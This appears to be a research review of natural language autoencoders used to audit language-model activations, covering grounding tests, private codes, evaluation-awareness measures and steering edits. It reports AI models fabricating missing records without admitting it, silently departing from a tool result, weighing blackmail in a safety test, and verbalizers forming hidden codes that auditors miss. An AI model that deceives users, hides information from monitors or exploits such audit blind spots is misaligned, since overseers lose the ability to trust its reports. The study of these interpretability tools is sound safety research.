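This test can show that a stylistic habit is unnecessary. If replacing "requires a noun" with "suggests a noun" leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the stronger verb isn't carrying information about the activation. The test can't detect a habit of content, such as the one learned from the earlier example's teacher, which describes dogs as cats. A paraphrase would replace "cats" with "felines", and the reconstructor would probably still produce a dog activation.

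### Changing a claim and measuring the drop

Dingeto tests a specific claim by replacing it with a false or different alternative and leaving the rest of the explanation alone. The test uses a reconstruction score based on the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation R(z) and the true activation h:

s(z) = (cos(R(z), h) − f) / (1 − f)

Here f is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from the wrong texts, so a score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. If z′ is the explanation with claim c changed, the drop is

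Δ(c) = s(z) − s(z′)

A claim is grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. For example, at a threshold of 0.05, "Berkeley" is grounded if changing it to "Cornell" lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.78. It would be grounded even if the source text were about Cornell, because the test compares the claim with the reconstructor's output, not with the text.

The released Qwen explanations scored 0.84 on average. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from them that a language model had chosen as salient, and found that very few were grounded.

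| Threshold for the drop | Grounded claims | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 64 |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 32 |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 24 |

Random variation is unlikely to explain the grounded claims, since 95 per cent of changes that carried no signal moved the score by less than 0.017. The quality of the edits matters more. One language model that Dingeto tried changed only the intended claim 68 per cent of the time. Most of its faulty edits also rewrote nearby text, which made grounded claims look about seven times as common. The final audit used a model that made valid edits 99 per cent of the time. Masking a claim with neutral filler gave almost the same results as these edits on which claims were grounded, and it doesn't require a second model to write the alternatives.

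The 2 per cent figure is only a lower bound because the score can easily miss a single name or date. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to explanations and ranked the topics by score, which recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. The score can also miss a grounded claim if the edit leaves another sentence that conveys the same fact.

The choice of alternative also limits what the test can detect. If the activation contains only "an American university", changing "Berkeley" to "Cornell" should make no difference, but changing it to "a bakery" might make a large one. An auditor who tries both and sees a drop only with "a bakery" can conclude that the general subject is grounded in the activation but the name isn't.

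Even so, the test probably isn't missing much detail in the activations. Probes recovered specific facts from them only about 6 per cent of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18 per cent for the general subject. Some of the missing facts may appear in later layers. For 316 false claims, Dingeto applied the target model's output layer to its activations and checked whether the correct word was among the 50 most likely tokens. It was among them 0.6 per cent of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10 per cent of the time near the end of the model.

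### Private codes and a second reconstructor

A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto studied how this happens by training small language models on artificial stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the first three details but before the activity and ending. Those two were random, so the activation could not contain them.

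The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs of the standard method, three on these stories and two on similar market listings. A private code is a false word that the reconstruction depends on because the two models have come to use it in their own way. For the affected details, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

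Dingeto exposed the codes with a second reconstructor that had never trained on the verbalizer's explanations. With it, the share of grounded claims about the affected details fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. Most true claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the second reconstructor wasn't just worse overall. Another reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

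The warm start may have made some of these codes possible. Its descriptions covered the full story, so the verbalizer learned to name an activity and an ending that the activation couldn't contain. Later training could then use those parts of the sentence to encode other information. If so, a habit of always filling in a certain detail can look harmless and still become a channel for a code. Ordinary NLAs may produce codes at a different rate, because their later training uses GRPO, while the toy NLAs were repeatedly trained on their own best-scoring explanations.

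Denamganaï looked for private conventions in the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B by running each NLA's explanations through the other's reconstructor. The two reconstructors produce activations for different target models, so Denamganaï instead compared each explanation with candidate accounts, using the same reconstructor to turn them all into vectors. The account whose vector was closest to the explanation's counted as the one selected.

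On Qwen's explanations, Qwen's reconstructor gained 17.8 per cent and Gemma's gained 18.1 per cent. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's. However, it gained 18 points less when the true accounts were paraphrased, and Denamganaï can't explain why. These results are mild evidence of a private convention in the Gemma NLA and no evidence of one in the Qwen NLA. We can infer little from them about conventions from the warm start, because both reconstructors probably first learned from summaries by the same teacher.

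### Supported and grounded claims

In one of Dingeto's stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation instead describes "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", who later paints and finds a shell. It scores 0.94, but none of its claims is both supported and grounded. The first row of the table therefore comes from a second explanation of the same story, for a target model that Dingeto had trained to keep such details readable.

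| Claim | Supported by the story? | Drop when changed | What it suggests about an inherited habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forest" | Yes | 0.32, grounded | A habit is unlikely if the claim changes correctly from story to story |
| "Mia" | Yes | 0.01, not grounded | A habit or a guess could be right by luck |
| "mirror" | No | 0.11, grounded | It may be a convention from the teacher or a code from later training |
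| "shell" | No | 0.00, not grounded | It may be a habit of filling in a detail that the activation lacks |

Claims that are both supported and grounded are the most trustworthy, but a claim made out of habit can pass both tests. If the teacher described nearly every text as English, the verbalizer might do the same regardless of the activation. The claim would usually be true, and changing "English" to "French" might well make the reconstruction worse. The auditor can detect this habit by running the NLA on French texts.

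"Mia" is correct, but the reconstruction hardly depends on it, perhaps because other words already carried the same information. The verbalizer may still have read the name from the activation. An auditor can use a claim like this if the source text confirms it, but can't cite the reconstruction as evidence that the target model's activation contained that information.

"Shell" is the easiest of the four claims to dismiss because the activation couldn't contain the ending, the claim is false, and changing it makes no difference. The verbalizer's output includes an ending because every description in its warm-start data included one.

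Grounded false claims like "mirror" are harder to interpret because the word carries information even though its ordinary meaning is wrong. A convention learned from the teacher also produces such claims. In the dogs and cats example, changing "cats" to "dogs" in an explanation of a dog text would make the reconstruction worse, so the false claim would count as grounded. Deleting "cats" would also raise the error, the claim would recur at nearby tokens, and a paraphrase would preserve it.

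A second reconstructor reveals this convention only if it was trained on different texts, because one trained on the same teacher's summaries would also turn "cats" into a dog activation. The builder should train a fresh copy of the target model on summaries of the same documents written by another teacher, or by the same teacher with a prompt that removes the suspected habit. If changing "cats" to "dogs" lowers the original reconstructor's score but raises the new one's, the convention came from the original pair's training. Repeating the test with the original reconstructor's checkpoint from the end of the warm start would show whether the convention existed before reconstruction training.

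Changing the teacher may not help if both teachers share an assumption. For example, two language models could easily both write that a model reading a benchmark question suspects it is being tested. The claim would then count as grounded with reconstructors trained on either teacher's summaries, and readers could not tell from the source text whether it was true.

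## Judging claims about what a model believes or intends

Claims about the target model's beliefs, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, are the hardest to check. In one safety evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 plays an assistant that learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model declines, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. Yet one explanation contains the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

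The verbalizer could have written this without reading any suspicion from the activation. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6, which sometimes writes in this evaluation that the situation looks like a test. If the activation conveyed only that an AI assistant had discovered an affair, the verbalizer might recognize the scenario as a likely test and attribute that suspicion to the target model.

The vocabulary of belief also existed before the verbalizer received any activations. The teacher was prompted to say what a model must be "thinking about", but it mostly summarized ordinary documents, so it is an unlikely source for the word "me". That word more likely came from the verbalizer's own weights. Šekrst and Geld cite research suggesting that language models learn to talk about themselves from their training rather than by reading their internal states, and point out that the verbalizer inherits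 this way of talking.

### How often explanations mention a test

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and generated explanations for them. A language model then checked each explanation for references to a test. They flagged the whole transcript if any of the 50 explanations contained one. Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97 per cent.

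The grader flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The grader also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from below 1 to about 14 per cent, so a result just above 5 per cent means little. The two false alarms also suggest that the measure responds to testing as a topic, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

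The 97 per cent agreement shows that the grader applied the researchers' definition consistently, but the definition is broad. Explanations that counted as aware include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions". These name the style of a well-known benchmark, which a model could recognize without believing that it is being tested.

The percentages are hard to interpret because one explanation is enough to flag a transcript. On SWE-bench Verified, 26 per cent of transcripts were flagged, but perhaps only 0.5 per cent of the explanations mention a test, if each flagged transcript had one such explanation out of 50. The result also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If mentions were independent across tokens, the same rate of mentions would flag about 6 per cent of transcripts with 10 tokens and 45 per cent with 100. Fraser-Taliente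 and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

Explanations can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the explanations mentioned one. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response of several thousand, but even explanations of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it. An auditor therefore can't take the absence of suspicion in the explanations as evidence that the model had none.

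### What the manipulations rule out

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. One of their three manipulations compared evaluations with ordinary use.

Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

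Another experiment steered the model with a vector made by subtracting activations for a control prompt from those for a matching prompt that told the model it was being tested. Adding the vector made mentions of tests more common on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it made these mentions less common.

The table shows what different sources of the mentions would predict.

| Possible source | Evaluations compared with ordinary use | More realistic prompts | Adding the testing vector |
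|---|---|---|---|
| A habit that ignores the activation | No difference | No change | No change |
| The activation reflects a benchmark's format | More mentions | Fewer | No clear prediction |
| The activation reflects testing as a topic | More, if the text suggests testing | Fewer | More |
| The verbalizer recognizes the test itself | More | Fewer | More |
| The target model believes it is in a test | More | Fewer | More |
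| What happened | More on most evaluations | Fewer or no change | More |

These results rule out the first source as the main explanation but don't distinguish among the last three. Šekrst and Geld similarly object that although the manipulations show that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, a state that encoded artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

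Their objection is strongest for comparisons between texts. Formatting alone doesn't explain the steering result, because the two prompts used to make the vector were matched. But adding a vector for "this is a test" and then finding mentions of tests in the explanations mainly shows that the verbalizer can report what researchers inserted. Subtracting the vector is more informative, because the result suggests that the unsteered activations already contained something related to testing.

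Experiments with linear probes support the worry about formatting. Several studies, including *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compare benchmark questions with real chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by having a language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluations.

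| Probe training | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation items | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual kind of probe had learned to detect the format. It rarely misclassified ordinary requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone, so it was responding to the rigid template rather than the style. Devbunova concludes that the second probe had learned the real difference in context. That is less certain, because this probe was trained on examples of all four kinds and may only have learned to recognize each data set.

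An NLA might not share the probe's weakness. Format can also be a good reason for suspicion, since a model that sees four lettered options may sensibly infer that it is in a test. Still, running the NLA measure on the same four kinds of prompt would be a much better check than the realism edits, which change format and apparent purpose together. If ordinary requests in benchmark format produced as many mentions of tests as real benchmarks, an auditor should report only that the model recognizes a format and make no claim about what it believes.

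### The weight of an unprompted claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to asking the model whether the conversation is a test. When asked, the model can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't drawn while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so they expect it to add less inference of its own, and its training rewards it for encoding that activation fully.

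They also give an unprompted claim more weight than an activation oracle's answer, because the question can suggest the answer. The same concern shaped *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures awareness with 20 closed questions about a transcript. Seventeen ask about evaluation directly. The designers added the other three, which are indirect, because the word "evaluation" may invite answers based on keywords.

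This is a good reason to take notice when an NLA mentions a test unprompted, but a weaker reason to believe the claim, because a full encoding doesn't have to be an accurate description. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor. If someone replaced the second part, which is about what the state does, with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction would get worse only if the new words moved the rebuilt vector away from the true one.

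The deletion tests on the Opus 4.6 NLA covered only claims about the input text, so they don't answer this objection. Nobody knows whether true claims about beliefs help reconstruction more than false ones.

### Editing a belief and watching the model

Changing a state and observing the model's behaviour is a more direct test of what the state does. In a toy experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a function that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

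The researchers took explanations of the activation at the end of the reward function and changed "reward" to "penalty". If z is the original explanation, z′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, the edit gives a direction

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

which they rescaled and added to the activation h at that one token:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength, and Δ is an average over five sampled explanations. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

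This is a better test than changing "rabbit" to "mouse", where the edited text contained the word the model went on to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the added vector much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state would then affect the answer, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

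By the formula for Δ, the activation affects Δ only through the wording of the explanation, so typing the two texts by hand would produce the same vector. The result therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into a direction that influences the model, but it is much weaker evidence that the original activation contained a belief about reward.

Researchers could tell the readings apart by asking the model for any whole number, with no reward function in the prompt, and adding the same vector. If odd numbers became more common, the vector would be acting as a new instruction. Researchers should also report the length of Δ before rescaling, because the formula produces an equally strong push whether the edit changed the reconstruction a lot or hardly at all.

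Replacing the activation is a stricter test than adding to it, because replacement removes the original state. In the rhyme experiment, replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. The reward experiment is also fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

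A larger application shows that edits can steer a model well even when the explanations are poor. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and used it to make the model recheck its work less often. At 35 points in one maths solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko replaced the end of the explanation with a fixed prediction that the solution would continue. Adding the average of the resulting directions at paragraph breaks in new problems shortened the output by 45.8 per cent on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points.

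The NLA's FVE on reasoning text was just 0.30, and Vitenko prints an explanation that quotes a sentence not in the solution. Editing an explanation to predict doubt did not make the model express more doubt, although reversing the first direction did. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written text would steer as well as edited explanations, so the successful steering doesn't show that the verbalizer read anything useful from the activations.

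### Checking claims about what changed an answer

Researchers can check some claims about a model's processing. For example, they can find out whether a hint changed a model's answer by asking the question again without the hint.

Denamganaï did this with multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer without written reasoning. One hint gave a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and another was a snippet of grading code. The same hint changed the model's answer in some cases and matched the answer it would have given anyway in the others, so transcripts from the two kinds of cases looked alike.

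A judge who knows the subject can often tell whether a hint changed a model's answer without any information about the model, because such hints mostly point to wrong options. For Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, calling the hint decisive whenever its option was wrong gave an AUC of 0.82. Once Denamganaï removed this shortcut, judges could tell little about the hint's influence from the NLA explanations, which never mentioned the hint. A linear probe did find signs of that influence in the activations.

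Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found a similar result with opinion questions, which have no correct answer for a judge to know. Using the explanations, a simple classifier could identify the model's answer almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.98) and could usually identify which option the influence favoured. But it could barely detect whether the influence had changed the answer, as the table shows for two kinds of influence.

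| Influence | AUC from explanations | AUC from the answer alone | AUC from a probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user states a preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| A survey reports what most people chose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The explanations added no information beyond the answer. The classifier scored 0.83 to 0.92 on another data set, but that set covers only 32 distinct claims, which makes similarities between questions easier to exploit.

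Sood also added to each explanation a sentence that correctly stated whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. Reconstruction was no better with this sentence than with a false one stating the opposite, and both gave worse reconstructions than an unrelated sentence. The reconstructor had probably never trained on sentences like these, so it may be unable to use them. Still, the result is consistent with the view that reconstruction training does not reward the verbalizer for reporting this kind of cause.

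The hint test by Bazzani and Mossing was larger, with 438 cases in which a misleading hint changed the answer and 438 in which it didn't. Its scores stayed flat after iteration 100. The successful probes make it less likely that activations generally lack this information, though they were used on other models and different tasks. Whether or not the activations contain it, an auditor shouldn't rely on an NLA to reveal that a user's opinion or a hint swayed the model.

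Explanations may be more useful for detecting invented records. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented the missing information without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge found signs of fabrication in only about 1 per cent of explanations for honest transcripts. However, the scores varied a lot between training runs, and a state that marks a record as made up is not the same as an intention to deceive.

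### Writing down what the evidence supports

The tokens at which explanations mention deception can limit what an auditor may conclude. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers don't conclude that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

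An auditor can write "the model relied on an answer it had already calculated" because that separate method supports it, but "the model knew it was deceiving the user" is still a hypothesis. The next table applies the same approach to the claim that a model suspects it is being tested.

| Evidence | Strongest statement it allows |
|---|---|
| One explanation mentions a test | The verbalizer mentioned a test when given this activation |
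| Mentions are much more common on evaluations than in ordinary use | The activations differ between the two, and the verbalizer describes the difference in terms of tests |
| The difference remains when format and topic are the same | The activations reflect something about evaluations beyond format and topic |
| Removing the state also changes how the model behaves | The state affects the model's behaviour in these evaluations |
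| The state responds to many different signs of a test, and the model acts on it consistently | The model behaves as if it believes it is in a test |

The Opus 4.6 study supports the second statement well, and its steering results give some support to the third. The finding on SWE-bench Verified should therefore read: "In 26 per cent of transcripts, at least one of the sampled explanations referred to a test or named a benchmark." The wording "Claude suspected a test 26 per cent of the time" would go far beyond what the study measured.

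Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of an explanation in separate fields, one for what identifies the state and one for what the state supposedly does. Anything in the second field would count as a hypothesis until someone had tested it by changing the state. They also want auditors to publish the error rate for claims that can be checked as a minimum for claims that can't. This is a sensible working assumption when a mistake would be serious, though claims about beliefs may be wrong less often than claims about names.

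Careful wording matters because readers outside the field see the conclusions without the caveats. Anthropic announced NLAs as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads such descriptions could treat an explanation as testimony, or take the lack of a worrying explanation as proof that a model is safe.

### Separating the wording from the content

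No published study appears to have compared warm starts that differ only in their mental-state vocabulary. The experiments with planted sentences about Carthage changed opinions and facts, so they don't show what happens to a phrase like "the model suspects".

A builder could run this comparison by editing one set of teacher summaries into two versions. One version would use "the model suspects a test" where the other uses "the text resembles a test", with the same facts, order and approximate length. The summaries would need to cover many chats as well as web pages. The builder would then train an NLA on each version, preferably with three random seeds, and run the NLAs on the same activations from evaluations and ordinary conversations.

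If the first NLA's explanations mentioned suspicion wherever the second's mentioned resemblance, the language of belief would come from the warm start. If both mentioned suspicion, the builder should check the second NLA's checkpoint from the end of its warm start. Suspicion that already appeared there would point to the verbalizer's original weights, while suspicion that appeared only later would point to reconstruction training. If both sets of explanations distinguished evaluations from ordinary conversations, in whichever words, that would be good evidence that the activations carry information about the difference.

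An auditor can instead use the rewording test, which takes less work. The auditor changes "suspects" to "resembles" throughout a set of existing explanations and compares the reconstruction errors of the two versions. If the errors are equal on average, the auditor should use "resembles" because it is the more modest claim.

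## Changing the training to reduce inherited bias

If a habit persists after reconstruction training, a builder can rewrite the teacher's summaries and start again, as Bauer and colleagues did with their oracle's questions. Several groups have instead changed the later training. Their changes reduce some errors, but most also introduce a new bias that can shape the explanations.

### Rewarding accurate claims

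Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for factual accuracy at the end of training. They took three NLAs that had finished 500 iterations of reconstruction training and trained each for 50 more. For each activation, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text up to that point, four sampled continuations, and the group of explanations in shuffled order. It gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and the reward became

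r(h, z) + c · (s − 5)/4

They set c to 0.0213, so that the judge's scores accounted for about half of the variance in the reward.

Claims about the text became much more accurate. The only clear loss was that explanations were less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. This is unsurprising, because an added concept doesn't appear in the text, and the judge penalizes claims that the text contradicts. Reporting of secret words didn't get noticeably worse in 50 iterations, but a longer run could make an NLA worse at reporting information that an auditor can't get from the text.

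Bazzani and Mossing first used the reward throughout training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the explanations became vague. The ordinary NLA had invented two universities when explaining the text about Cornell gift cards. For the same text, the NLA trained with the extra reward wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation" and added that the setting was probably a university.

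That is arguably an improvement, since the activation may not contain the university's name. Other explanations lost more detail. One for a page of music tags began "Music listing involving release or artist context", which would fit almost any page about music. A probe can help tell the two cases apart, because an explanation is too vague if it omits a detail that the probe can recover from the activation. In the short final phase, the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

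The judge writes none of the explanations, but its scores affect which ones become more common. Under its instructions, claims about a model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". The instructions also reserve the lowest score for explanations that are mostly invented, wrong or impossible to check, so an explanation devoted to the model's suspicions would score badly even if it were right. But an occasional inherited phrase about suspicion could survive, and readers might trust it more because the claims around it had become accurate.

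Opus 4.8 also graded the accuracy of the finished explanations, so some of the gain may come from learning what Opus rates as accurate. A judge from another developer would be a better test.

Dingeto tried rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on, starting from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. One version was trained on the best-scoring samples and another with GRPO. Both raised the score they were trained on, but a separate audit found no clear change. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1 per cent of specific claims were grounded before this training, and 2.5 and 2.0 per cent afterwards. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Anyone who adds a new reward needs a separate measure of what it is supposed to improve.

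### Giving the verbalizer more context

Another approach is to narrow the information gap between the teacher, which reads the whole text, and the verbalizer, which receives one vector. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, plus a learned weighted average of activations from earlier positions. The average helped it identify when a book was written but made little difference on their other evaluations. Missing context is therefore probably not the only cause of false claims, although one averaged vector may be a poor way to supply that context.

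Providing the activations at 12 consecutive positions separately had the side effect of producing longer quotations from the source. The longest match between an explanation and the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Quotations are more likely to be accurate, but they give an auditor no information beyond the source text.

### Rewarding more than the average activation

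An ordinary reconstructor predicts a single activation from each explanation. When several activations fit the explanation, the best prediction points towards their average. Let H be one of these activations, μ their average and u the prediction, with H and u both of length 1. The expected squared error is

E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2μ·u

The error is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, where it equals 2 − 2‖μ‖. An explanation can therefore improve the reconstruction only by changing the average.

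Lek and colleagues illustrate the problem with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no explanation. The explanation "right or up" also rules out two directions. The average of the remaining two, (0.5, 0.5), has a length of about 0.71, so the error falls to 0.59. The two explanations are equally informative, but only the second increases the ordinary reward.

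Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation and of the noise the copy contains. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise.

Suppose the true activation is right, (1, 0), b is 0.6 times a, and the noise has moved the copy to a·(0.55, 0.5), roughly between right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. Given the explanation "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the squared error drops to 0.008. The explanation now gets credit for this improvement.

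The full reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ, for λ from −8 to 8

λ is log(a²/b²), and ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" earns about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, more than no explanation. That is exactly the information gained by halving the number of possibilities. In practice, about 96 per cent of the variance that ranked competing explanations came from the middle half of the range. With very little noise the copy gives the activation away, and with almost nothing but noise the task becomes ordinary reconstruction.

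Flow-NLA is harder to train because the reconstructor has to model a whole distribution that shifts as the verbalizer learns, and scoring an explanation requires predictions at several noise levels. To keep the reward stable, Lek and colleagues scored explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's weights.

The table compares Flow-NLA with their ordinary NLAs for the same target models.

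| Target model | Reward | Classification | Behaviour (F1) | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
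| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

False or unsupported claims fell by 8 to 17 percentage points on all three models, with only small changes in usefulness. This is the best published evidence that a different reward can reduce confabulation without a judge that reads the source text. The four-direction example doesn't explain the reduction, because it concerns lost information rather than false statements. The methods differed in the averaged reconstructor as well as the reward, so training an ordinary NLA with the same averaging would show how much of the gain comes from the reward.

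Flow-NLA does less to reduce inherited bias. It still begins by training the verbalizer on a teacher's summaries, and it keeps the KL penalty that ties the verbalizer to them. Late in training, the share of false or unsupported claims was near or below its level at the end of this supervised stage. Flow-NLA therefore mainly prevents the increase that ordinary training causes, and most of the initial errors remain.

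It also can't correct a consistent convention, such as describing dogs as cats, because "cats" then narrows down the possible activations as well as "dogs" would. Denamganaï's argument about swapped explanations applies here too.

### Penalizing length and changing the reward's shape

In the Qwen3-8B runs described earlier, a penalty of 0.002 per token shortened explanations by about 40 per cent and lowered FVE only slightly. Some of the removed text was presumably inherited filler.

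In the earlier example, omitting the constant 12-token sentence had to raise the reward by 0.069. The length penalty of 0.002 per token contributes 0.024, about a third of that. With GRPO's normalization, the required gain was only 0.0035, so the penalty alone would be more than enough.

But a length penalty removes whatever helps reconstruction least per token, which can include what the auditor wants to know. A suspicion of being tested may make up a small part of an activation, while the last few words of the input make up a large part. Under the strictest penalties, mostly those last few words survived. Moderate penalties may also leave the teacher's style in place. In smaller tests on Anthropic's released NLAs, explanations trained with a penalty looked like shortened versions of the originals.

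Nobody has systematically measured whether filler or useful content disappears first when explanations are shortened. A builder could train several NLAs from the same warm start with increasing length penalties, then count the teacher's stock phrases, the claims about themes and the claims about the user at each length. Until someone does this, a claim's absence from a shortened explanation is even weaker evidence than usual that the activation lacks the information.

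Removing the logarithm from the reward is a simpler change. When they did this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw better writing, slower training, and slightly lower scores on their chain-of-thought evaluations.

Removing the logarithm may improve the writing partly by keeping explanations closer to the teacher's prose, including any unwanted habits. At an error of 0.2, removing it without changing β makes the KL penalty about five times as strong relative to the reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels much of this increase, so the size of the increase depends on the implementation. A builder who makes this change should repeat the habit counts as well as check readability.

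### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the explainer. In this method, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), researchers choose some content and train simple linear classifiers, called heads, to predict it from the activations at one layer. The target model trains alongside them to minimize

L = L(language) + w · L(heads)

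where w sets how much the heads matter compared with ordinary next-token prediction. Dingeto then trains new probes to check that the content is readable, since the heads and the model could have adapted to each other.

In the toy experiments, verbalizers for ordinary and RECAP target models had the same warm start. Private codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary models and in none of the five with RECAP models. Verbalizers for the RECAP models stated nearly all the chosen details correctly, and the language loss rose by only 0.001 nats. This suggests that codes develop when the warm start trains a verbalizer to state details that it can't easily read from the activation.

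The explainer still invented later events. In one test, 706 of 800 claims about details that came after the activation were false with RECAP, compared with 698 of 800 without it. These inventions no longer affected the reconstruction, but a reader would still see them.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. Dingeto trained it to keep 64 chosen words readable, and the AUC of new probes rose from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. The model's loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. Yet only 44 to 46 per cent of the words that a new verbalizer stated were correct, up from about 6 per cent. For the chosen words, an auditor would do better to use the probe than the verbalizer. Keeping 512 words readable raised the loss much more, by between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

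RECAP moves the researcher's choice of what matters from the explainer to the target model. In Dingeto's runs, content that nobody had chosen did not become more readable. If researchers chose "evaluation" but not "reward", explanations might become more reliable about one than the other, and their wording wouldn't show this. The method also can't help an auditor who isn't allowed to retrain a finished model.

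The benefit fades if training stops using the heads. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without them, a new probe's accuracy at identifying which of the 64 words was present fell from 99 to 32 per cent. When the heads were used at every tenth step, accuracy was still 89 per cent after 2,000 steps. Even content that a probe can read from the activation may play no role in the model's behaviour, since changing the activation barely affected that behaviour.

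### Comparing several warm starts

All of these changes still require some initial examples, so a builder can train several explainers from different examples and give more weight to the claims they share. No published study appears to have tested this, so the following design is a proposal.

| Explainer | Teacher | Examples for the warm start | What a difference from explainer A could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
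| A | Claude | The usual list of predictive features | – |
| B | Claude | The same examples, with a different random seed | Chance |
| C | A model from another developer | The usual prompt | The teacher's influence |
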